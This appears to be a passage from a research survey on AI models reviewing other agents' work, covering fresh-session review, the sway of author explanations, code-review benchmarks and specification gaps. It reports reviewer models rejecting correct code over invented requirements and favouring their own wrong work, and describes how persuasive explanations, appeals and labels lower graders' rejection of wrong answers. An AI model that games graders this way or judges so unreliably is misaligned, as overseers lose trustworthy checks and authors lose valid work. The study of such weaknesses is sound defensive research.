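Song's *Cross-Context Review* tested how well fresh sessions review work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, a function for counting business days excluded Sundays but counted Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews.

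The table gives the corrected results from the second version of the paper. The last column compares each F1 score with that of the fresh review that saw only the artifact. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Review | What the reviewer reads | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, artifact only | The artifact | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | – |
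| Same session, once | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh, with original prompt | The prompt and the artifact | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, repeated | The full history and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

F1 is averaged over individual reviews, so it differs slightly from the F1 you would calculate from the average precision and recall in the table. The fresh artifact-only review was significantly better than only one other condition, the repeated same-session review. It scored 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review but found slightly fewer of the planted errors. It found more of the critical ones, 40% compared with 32%, but Song didn't test that difference for significance.

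The first version of the paper had claimed much more. It stated that the ranking held in all three runs but tested only the first, in which the fresh review scored 37.2%. The fresh review scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs and came first in neither. In the third run, it was level with the repeated same-session review.

Song later audited the records and excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded run had an F1 of 19.4%. The fresh review is significantly better than the repeated same-session review with or without that run (p = 0.004), but it is significantly better than the other two alternatives only if the run is included. Excluding the run went against Song's earlier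 claim, which makes the decision more credible.

No raw output survives in the remaining records, only findings that the session managing the experiment copied into structured files. Song describes every review as running in a separate process with no text carried over, but Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* adds that nobody recorded the prompts these reviewers received, so it is unclear how much of the history the "same-session" reviewers were given.

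Even in the best condition, reviewers found fewer than 1.5 of the five planted errors per artifact. The reviewers may have been weak, but the automatic scoring could also have missed correct findings. It matched each finding to a planted error by location, keywords and error type, and Song didn't check the matches by hand. The scoring could also credit a comment on the right line that described the wrong problem. The keywords were mostly Korean, while 20 of the 30 fresh artifact-only reviews in the first run were in English, so the scoring may have undercounted what those reviews found. But the model may also review better in English, so Song can't say which way the language difference affected the result.

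The experiment may also have understated the benefit of a new session because the model planted the errors in separate sessions, after it had written the originals. In the refund case, the conversation contains a plan and a claim of success that both support the wrong date. But a conversation that produced a correct function for business days doesn't support a mistake that another session added later, and it might even help the reviewer notice the change.

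Song's newer paper reuses these records, so it isn't an independent replication. The experiment supports using a fresh session for a second review, which is fairly narrow advice. Khullar and colleagues' result is a stronger reason to use one for the first review as well, and starting a new session takes little effort.

### The same model with the same specification

A new session runs on the same weights, so it may miss the same errors for the same reasons. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 59.9% between a fresh artifact-only review and a same-session review, 52.2% between two fresh artifact-only reviews, and 61.8% between two same-session reviews. Changing the session thus made the findings no more different than running the same kind of review again. Overlap depends partly on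 how many errors each review finds, but these results don't clearly show that a fresh session leads the model to different errors.

A second fresh session can find new errors if it checks for different things. Song had fresh sessions review a draft of *Cross-Context Review*. One found 15 errors, mostly in the numbers and the structure. A later one focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. This is an anecdote with no same-session comparison, and the change of task may entirely explain the new findings.

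Teams also give both agents some of the same material. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes audits of code and its formal specifications in fresh sessions. In a later audit, GPT-5.6 Sol started a new session with instructions to distrust earlier passing verdicts, but it belonged to the same model family as the author and could read the previous audit. In an earlier audit, the auditor received the task statement and a reference implementation. If the task statement is wrong, the auditor starts from the same mistake as the author, even in a new session.

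## Does the author's explanation lead reviewers to accept errors?

Even in a new session, a reviewer usually reads something the author wrote about the work. This could be a comment such as "implemented as specified" above the refund function, a commit message, the description of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) or the reasoning that led to an answer. An author agent can write such text just as fluently when the work is wrong.

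### Changing only the explanation

To isolate the effect of an author's explanation, an experiment has to give the same reviewer the same artifact with and without the explanation. If the artifacts differ, those differences might account for the result. Song's *Cross-Context Review* doesn't isolate the effect because its same-session reviewers had the whole session history, not just an explanation. The experiment also needs to include correct artifacts, to show whether the explanation makes reviewers worse at telling correct work from flawed work or more willing to accept both.

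*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called JUPE. Its judges are multimodal models that see an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rate the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The two lower ratings count as a rejection. The images include medical scans, charts and pictures that tempt models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 answers in the main set, of which 96 are wrong and 84 are correct.

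Fourteen judges from five model families rated each answer alone and then with different explanations. The plain explanation is a short justification written after the answer. For a chart question about which country ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita, it describes looking at the right-hand edge and finding Pakistan lowest, with Ethiopia just above it. The reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with its answer. For the persuasive versions, the model rewrote this working using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement or threats.

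The two controls were a vacuous explanation, made of phrases about "key visual elements" that would fit any image, and a mismatched explanation, which was a reasoning trace for a different question in the same field.

| What accompanies the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
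| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Vacuous explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the 14 judges, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain explanations and by 13.8 points with reasoning traces, but the rejection rate for correct answers fell by almost as much.

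The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to the average rates. Without an explanation, z(42.4%) is −0.192 and z(23.3%) is −0.729. Their difference gives a d′ of 0.54, and minus half their sum gives a c of 0.46. With a plain explanation, the two z values are −0.533 and −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is 0.84. The judges accepted answers much more readily with the explanation, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed.

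Cai and colleagues did this calculation for each judge and then averaged the results. With plain explanations, the threshold moved by 0.39 towards acceptance, far too much to be chance. The average d′ rose by 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.26), so the explanations may have slightly improved or slightly reduced discriminability.

Even when a judge had called a wrong answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% of the time for a vacuous explanation. The judges do read the explanations, because they rejected more than half of the correct answers when the explanation was about something else. They were much less sensitive to whether an explanation that fit the question was false.

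The persuasive versions had no more effect than the plain ones. Three models also rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. An author agent's explanation can therefore reduce rejections even when the agent isn't trying to persuade.

A team could easily overlook the additional errors that a reviewer accepts when it sees explanations, because its accuracy and precision can rise at the same time. Suppose 20 of 100 artifacts are wrong and a reviewer rejects wrong and correct artifacts at the average rates from JUPE. Without explanations, it rejects about 8 of the wrong artifacts and 19 of the correct ones. With plain explanations, it rejects about 6 and 10. It accepts two or three more errors, but its accuracy rises from 70% to 76% and its precision from 31% to 37% because it rejects fewer correct artifacts.

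### Weak and strong judges

The effect varied widely between judges. Reading an explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points in the eight open-source models and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary models. It raised the rate in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

With plain explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection of wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7%. Its threshold moved by nearly the same small amount with vacuous text, so the content of the arguments seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection of wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer correct answers, which raised its d′ by 0.50. But vacuous text raised its d′ by 0.29, so much of the gain probably didn't come from the explanations' content. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, Luna did follow the general pattern,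 and its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8%.

Persuasive explanations led judges to reject fewer wrong answers, even on questions the judges could usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues gave the judges deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy on their own. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 7 points when the wrong answers came with a persuasive explanation.

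The proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these results may not apply to agents that reason at length. Asking six open-source judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced the effect only slightly, but none of the judges could open files or run tests.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared weaker and stronger judges on text. Each judge saw an answer with or without the reasoning that had produced it. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The study gives the judges' errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts these shares into detection and false-rejection rates.

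| Judge | Detection rate, without → with reasoning | False-rejection rate, without → with reasoning | d′, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

The weak judge accepted nearly everything once it read the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence, and Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that becomes stricter will score better on this set. Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers. The reasoning made strong judges stricter and weak judges more lenient, but it made none of these four better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. With only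 116 correct answers, the smaller differences in d′ could be due to chance.

Strong judges weren't always stricter. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges accepted more answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong.

The judges also reacted to features unrelated to correctness. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When such sentences came at the end, the rate fell only to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted just 1% of answers with the sentences at the start, although 44.8% were correct.

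Starting a fresh session may help a reviewer partly because it leaves the old reasoning behind. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them straight after writing them. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% when it could read the reasoning and 53.7% when it could not. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved similarly, but a 32-billion-parameter one accepted most answers in every condition. For the two smaller models, a new session that included the old reasoning was no improvement.

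### Appeals and labels

Some text that accompanies an artifact makes no argument about it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such text to faulty solutions of mathematics problems and had 14 models grade them from 0 to 5. One addition told the grader that the method matched reasoning it had "consistently supported". Another stated that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, as a commit message might state that the security team has approved a change.

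For four of the graders, Hwang and colleagues counted how often each technique raised the average score across six sets of problems. An appeal to the responder's effort raised it in 23 of 24 cases, an appeal to the grader's past judgments in 22, the claim about an expert in 18, and a plea for sympathy in only 7. The increases were small. The largest, from the appeal to past judgments, averaged 3.55% in the cases where it worked, or about 0.12 points on a solution that would otherwise get 3.5.

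All the solutions contained errors, so this experiment can't show whether persuasion made the graders more lenient in general or worse at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. The two Qwen graders also had a more basic weakness. They gave the faulty solutions average scores between 2.6 and 3.7 out of 5 even before anyone tried to persuade them.

A label alone may also affect how judges rank summaries. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. The judges saw the pair without labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, or with a badge that looked credible but carried no information. The summaries stayed the same, so any systematic change from the unlabelled ranking must come from the label.

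Tapwal and colleagues report that the labels had a substantial influence. They also checked cases where the verdict stayed the same, since a judge may keep its verdict but change its reasons to suit the label. Those reasons could mislead a person who reads the review to decide whether to trust it. But for code, Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author changed ratings very little, so the effect of labels probably depends on the task.

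### Claims in pull requests and code comments

Code comments are part of the artifact a reviewer checks, and one test in JUPE is roughly similar. Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and the answer into a single text for six open-source judges. A plain explanation then raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers by 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points when the explanation and the answer were separate.

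*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents review real code. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the software with little or no human supervision. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and another 800 from two large company repositories. Each task is a pull request with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer found the bug before the change was merged; in the rest, the bug got past review, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the change that caused it.

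The reviewer agent gets a copy of the project, the change, and the pull request's title and description, but it isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a ranked list of findings, and three models vote on whether any finding identifies the known bug. The researchers checked a sample of 40 tasks by hand, and 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have found.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug among its first five findings in 79.6% of tasks where a human had caught the bug before the merge and in 64.2% of the others. Its average was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on the company repositories, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. The benchmark doesn't score false alarms.

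Yang and colleagues also replaced the default instructions, which limited reviews to important findings, with a prompt for a comprehensive list. Detection within the first five findings rose by 5 to 6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at a similar cost. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.3 points on one half of the tasks and lost 1.8 on the other, while its average list grew from about six findings to ten. GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 2.8 points from setups with several agents, at 3.7 times the cost.

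When agents missed the bug, they had usually opened the file containing it. Agents opened that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at 20 tasks and found a few cases where agents had trusted the author too much. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model endorsed the code. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

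A description can also steer the reviewer's attention. The odds of finding the known bug were about half as high in pull requests meant to fix an earlier bug as in those that added a feature, after adjusting for factors such as size. At that ratio, a reviewer who finds 60% of bugs in new features would find about 44% in bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because reviewers concentrate on whether the fix is plausible and pay less attention to what else it might break.

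The reviewer agents saw the description in every run, so the benchmark can't show how many more bugs they would have found without it.

### When the explanation helps

Explanations can also contain information that the artifact lacks. In an example from Tu and colleagues, a model concludes that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning mentions that some sources give 1957, the right answer. A judge that sees only "1958" doesn't get this hint. Similarly, if the author of the refund function had written "the 30 days start when the customer places the order", a reviewer with the specification could notice the error at once, without working out which date each variable holds.

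The Selenium case can also support giving reviewers the author's explanation. The author had described the intended behaviour, which a reviewer needed to know to see that the condition was wrong. The agents erred because they took a description of what the code should do as evidence of what it did. Without the description, they would have needed another source for the intended behaviour, and many pull requests have none.

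### Withholding, delaying or checking the explanation

The first row of the JUPE table shows what happens when the explanation is withheld. Compared with judges who see plain explanations, judges who see none catch 12.7 more of every 100 wrong answers but also reject 10.7 more of every 100 correct ones. A harsher prompt could have a similar effect. The advantage of withholding the explanation is that the author's text can't influence how strict the reviewer is, but JUPE gives no clear evidence that it helps judges tell correct answers from wrong ones.

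Withholding the author's explanation is also harder in software. A script can leave out the pull request description fairly easily, but comments are in the code, and commit messages are in the project's history. Deleting comments can remove useful facts, such as the reason for a strange workaround. None of these studies compared reviews of the same code with and without its comments or commit messages.

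Warning judges about an explanation does little if they still see it. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence instructions on ten judges. The judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 24.4% when they saw a persuasive one. Warning them that the explanation might bias them raised the second rate to 25.3%, and asking them to summarise the explanation first left it almost unchanged at 24.2%. Telling them to accept answers conservatively worked best, raising the rate to 30.4%, but it also raised false rejections from 11.3% to 14.3%. The effect of this instruction varied widely between judges, from a gain of 22.7 points for one Gemma model to a loss of 1 point for an InternVL model.

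Another option is to withhold the explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict based on the artifact and the specification. The reviewer then reads the explanation and may revise its verdict. This resembles blind verification in forensics, where the second examiner works without knowing the first one's conclusion. The explanation can't affect the first verdict, and comparing the two verdicts shows how much it affected the second.

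None of these experiments tested this procedure with model reviewers. The closest instruction in JUPE told judges to work out their own answer before checking the proposed one. It raised rejection of wrong answers from 24.4% to 27.5%, but the explanation was visible the whole time. Tapwal and colleagues have a condition called Reveal-After, but it shows a false label first and then the true one. In their proposed remedy, which is closer to this procedure, the judge writes notes with quotations from the source, can't change them afterwards, and has to base its scores on them. They report that this made judges considerably less sensitive to labels.

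Delayed disclosure could also make a reviewer less likely to correct its own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was much less likely to change an answer when it could see that it had chosen that answer earlier. A reviewer that has wrongly rejected a function might therefore ignore an explanation that resolves the problem. A fluent explanation could also lead the reviewer to withdraw a correct finding. A sensible rule would let the reviewer withdraw a finding only if it cites evidence from the code, a test or the specification.

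The reviewer can also treat each statement in the explanation as a claim to verify. To check "implemented as specified", it would find the refund rule, create an order that arrives nine days after purchase, and request a refund 26 days after delivery. The function would reject the request, showing that the claim is false. Yang and colleagues describe a similar check, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a video downloader's code on archived web pages and found that it extracted the required IDs from only two of nine livestream pages, a bug that other agents had missed.

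Checking claims takes more time than reading them, and it covers only what the author chose to mention. The author of the refund function never wrote that the test uses an order delivered on the day of purchase, so that gap wouldn't appear on a list of claims. A reviewer should therefore probably look for faults on its own before checking the author's claims, although this sequence also needs a controlled test.

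## Should a reviewer see only the specification and the result?

If a reviewer agent doesn't get the author's explanation, it needs some other way to know what the work should do. The strictest arrangement gives it only the specification and the artifact, so it has to form its own view of the task. Engineers have asked human reviewers to work in much this way for decades.

### Independent verification and validation

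Verification means checking a product against its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organisation other than the developer does both. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for this work, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine and can report their findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developer can't end an inconvenient review by cutting its funding.

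NASA founded its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in 1993, in response to recommendations from the commission on the Challenger accident and from the National Research Council. It's hard to tell from such programmes how many more errors reviewers find because they are independent. Projects that pay for IV&V tend to be those where failure would be most dangerous, so their error counts aren't comparable with those of other projects.

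An agent pipeline can copy managerial independence fairly easily. A script, rather than the author agent, starts the reviewer, writes its task message and sends its findings to a human as well as to the author agent. The script can also reserve a fixed number of model calls for the review, which serves as a separate budget. Technical independence is harder to copy, because a fresh session of the author's model has the same weights, whereas an engineer from another organisation has different training and experience.

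### Three ways to use the specification

In the simplest design, the reviewer compares the artifact with the specification clause by clause. It splits the specification into separate requirements, finds the part of the artifact that should meet each one, and decides whether it does. It then looks for behaviour that no requirement calls for. In the refund case, it takes the clause "within 30 days of delivery", finds the line that calculates the deadline, and reports that the line counts from the order date instead. The weakness of this design is that the reviewer sees the code before it has settled on its own interpretation of the clause, so it may adopt the one implied by a tidy calculation from the order date.

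A reviewer can avoid this by working out the expected answer before it opens the artifact. It first receives only the specification and a case, such as an order on 1 March, delivery on 10 March and a refund request on 5 April. It concludes that the shop owes the refund. After the pipeline records this answer, the reviewer sees that the function rejects the request. The answer and the function can't both be right, so the reviewer rereads the specification to find the mistake. This method takes more work because the reviewer repeats part of what the author did, and it only suits questions with a definite answer. Two good engineers could write quite different plans for moving the shop's database, so a difference from the reviewer's own plan would be little evidence of a mistake.

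The reviewer can also check narrow claims one at a time. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) introduced an early version of this for language models. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the facts in the draft, answers them and then corrects the draft. In the stricter versions, it can't see the draft while it answers the questions, so it can't copy its answers from the draft.

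"Does the refund period start on the order date?" suggests the author's answer, so it is better to ask "On what date does the refund period start?" The reviewer would answer that question from the specification, answer "Which date does the function use?" from the code, and compare the two answers. Like a check of the author's explanation, this method misses whatever the author left out. The parts can also fail in combination even when each claim is true.

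*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on an agent system for long tasks, describes a step called Statement Review that checks important claims against sources, computations and the record of which files each result came from. The system keeps records of plans, completed steps, failures and dependencies for inspection, but doesn't expose the model's private reasoning. This gives a reviewer the evidence behind a claim without the argument for it, which seems sensible. But the headline benchmark scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how many errors Statement Review catches.

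### Correct code that reviewers rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested a nearly pure form of direct comparison. Five models read a description of what a Python function should do, along with the function itself, and judged whether the function met the description without running the code. The more than 700 tasks came from three public benchmarks, and each had a correct and a faulty version, so the study could measure both how often the models rejected correct code and how often they accepted faulty code.

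They also used three prompts, asking the models for a yes or no alone, a yes or no with a short explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and corrected code. The table shows the share of correct functions that each model rejected on the two larger benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
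| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions. The full prompt made all five models stricter. On MBPP, it led GPT-4o to accept 19 fewer faulty functions but reject 267 more correct ones. On HumanEval, it changed almost nothing about Gemini's performance except the threshold for rejecting a function. Gemini's detection rate rose from 91.5% to 94.5% and its false-rejection rate from 25.6% to 34.1%, while d′ stayed at 2.0.

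The explanations themselves can't easily account for this, because the full prompt asked for the verdict first, then for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no. Including extra steps only for faulty code may suggest that the code has a fault.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for false rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. It invented a requirement in 14.1%, claimed a mistake at a boundary in 13.2%, and misread the description in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. These models therefore still added requirements of their own when they saw only the specification.

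Correct rejections could also mislead the author agent. When models rightly rejected faulty HumanEval functions, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly but, according to a GPT-4o judge, identified the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time. An author agent given the wrong type of bug would know that the result is wrong but might repair the wrong part.

One remedy was to test the reviewer's proposed fix. The researchers ran tests on both the original function and the fix, and overturned the rejection if only the original passed, or if both passed and gave the same outputs. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though most models accepted slightly more faulty functions. But the check relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would have less need for a reviewer.

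The tasks were short functions, most of the faults were planted, and several of the models are now old. Jin and Chen note that a reference solution may implement only one of several valid readings of a description, so some rejections counted as false may reflect another valid reading.

### Ten reviewers and 2,180 implementations

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested newer models on errors that coding agents had made themselves. The researchers built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, working on the code it had left after the previous request. The researchers then graded the result with hidden tests based on the project developers' own tests. On average, the ten agents finished 51% of the chains with every test passing.

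For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct one from another attempt by the same model at the same request. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 resulting items.

The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study had more information than those in Jin and Chen's. Each worked in a fresh container with the finished code in its repository, so it could look up callers and conventions. It could run code, make up to 60 model calls, and accept, reject or abstain. It could not see the author's identity or the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta don't print the review prompt or say directly whether it contained the request's specification. It almost certainly did, because the reviewers had to judge whether the implementation was correct. Cuadron and Gupta also don't say whether reviewers saw the specifications of earlier requests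 in the chain.

The table shows how often the reviewer accepted wrong work. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
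| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven reviewers accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models caught far more of the wrong implementations, but they rejected correct ones almost as often. Across all reviewers, 53% of verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. The rates correspond to a d′, a measure of how well a reviewer distinguishes correct implementations from wrong ones, of about 0.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 0.03 for GPT-6 Astra.

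Something about the request seems to have influenced GPT-6 Astra's verdicts much more than whether the code was right. It rejected about 59% of all items, so if it had decided each one by chance at that rate, its verdicts on the two implementations of a request would have differed in about 48% of pairs. The figures in the table imply that they differed in only about 16%. Perhaps some specifications made any implementation look incomplete, but the experiment doesn't show the reason.

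The three GPT models were more lenient with their own work even when the author's identity was hidden. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. They could barely tell correct implementations from wrong ones in either group, so the difference is mostly that they had a lower threshold for accepting their own.

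Some of the implementations labelled wrong may have met their specifications. In a separate analysis of 4,787 failed requests, a model judge attributed 795 of the failures, about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If 17% of the items labelled wrong in the review experiment were correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted them as often as it accepted other correct work, it would still have accepted about 74% of the items that really were wrong.

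Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected too much correct code and missed relatively few faults, while most of Cuadron and Gupta's accepted nearly all faulty code. The studies used different models, prompts and repository access, so we can't attribute the contrast to what the reviewers saw. The kind of fault probably matters a great deal, because a planted bug in a ten-line function is easier to find than a mistake that the author agent's own checks missed.

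### What a false rejection costs

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how a checker's false alarms affect the work. They ran 100 chains with a simulated supervisor that used the hidden tests and reported every real failure, but also rejected correct submissions with a set probability. After each rejection, the agent had one chance to repair its work.

| Share of correct submissions rejected | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
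|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 44% | 49% |
| 0% | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

About 98% of the false alarms left the work correct. But at the 50% rate, the agents used about a third of their model calls to answer false alarms, and most of the supervisor's benefit disappeared. GPT-6 Astra's false-rejection rate as a reviewer was higher, at 58%. It also missed about 40% of the wrong implementations, while the simulated supervisor missed none. Using it as the checker in such a chain could therefore help less than the bottom row suggests.

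A rejection is also more useful if it identifies the fault. In a version where each repair started in a new conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 16.8% of its failures when the message stated only that verification had failed, and 44.5% when it named the failing tests. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending such messages directly to the subagent that did the work, not just to the agent that delegated it. In IV&V terms, the delegating agent shouldn't be able to filter the findings.

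### When the specification has a gap

Reviewing against the specification assumes that the specification is unambiguous. Suppose that the shop's specification contains only the words "refunds within 30 days", and that the shop means 30 days from delivery. The customer's request on 5 April falls on day 35 counting from the order date, but on day 26 counting from delivery. An author agent that counts from the order date will write a function that fits the words but wrongly refuses the refund. A reviewer that reads the specification the same way will approve the function, even in a fresh session with no explanation from the author.

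Such a review can be worse than none. Suppose that any session, whichever model it uses, has a 70% chance of reading the rule as "from the order". Of 100 functions that author agents write, 70 will use the wrong date. The reviewer makes the same mistake 70% of the time, so it approves 49 of those 70. It also rejects 21 of the 30 correct functions, because they don't match its own reading. Its detection rate is 30%, its false-rejection rate is 70%, and d′ is −1.05. The share of wrong functions rises from 70% before the review to 84% among the 58 that the reviewer accepts.

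The two agents are independent here only in that neither has influenced the other. They make the same mistake because the wording leads both towards it, as with the inputs that most programmers get wrong in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A model from another family would help only if it tended to read the rule differently. A clear specification isn't enough to prevent shared errors either, since Knight and Leveson's programmers shared faults even after the researchers had removed the known ambiguities.

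The reviewer needs a verdict other than accept or reject for such cases. It could report that the specification doesn't settle the question, list the possible readings, and give a case where they differ, such as the request on 5 April. An employee who knows the shop's policy could decide that case in a minute. The reviewer should probably list the readings before it opens the code, since the code will reflect one of them. This only works if the reviewer notices that there is a second reading.

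A team can also review the specification before any agent uses it. Cuadron and Gupta did this because language models had written the specifications for their benchmark. Three models from different families checked whether each specification gave an engineer everything needed to satisfy the hidden tests. All three accepted 4,989 of 6,688 specifications in the first round. The reviewers made 8,539 reports of missing requirements in the other 25%, and models then rewrote most of those specifications until all three reviewers accepted them.

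The reviewers could compare each specification with the hidden tests, which a reviewer of the shop's refund rule couldn't do. Even so, the judge later blamed about 17% of failures on a mismatch between the tests and the specification. No human had reviewed the specifications or the judge's labels, so that figure is only a rough indication. It suggests that agreement among three model families doesn't guarantee a complete specification.

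The gap can also appear when a system rewrites the user's request. In *Apodex 1.1*, the system turns a request into an objective and a delivery contract, which defines what the agent must deliver and how to judge it. If the rewrite changed "within 30 days" to "within 30 days of the order", a reviewer who checked the result only against the contract would miss the mistake. A reviewer should therefore see the user's original words as well as any specification an agent derived from them.

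### Losing context along with the author's influence

A specification covers what should change but often leaves out what should stay the same. Suppose the shop's nightly payment job calls the refund function and expects a yes or a no. An author agent changes the function to return the number of days left instead. The new version could meet every sentence of the refund specification, but the payment job might treat any nonzero number as a yes, including a negative one. A reviewer that sees only the specification and the function cannot find this error.

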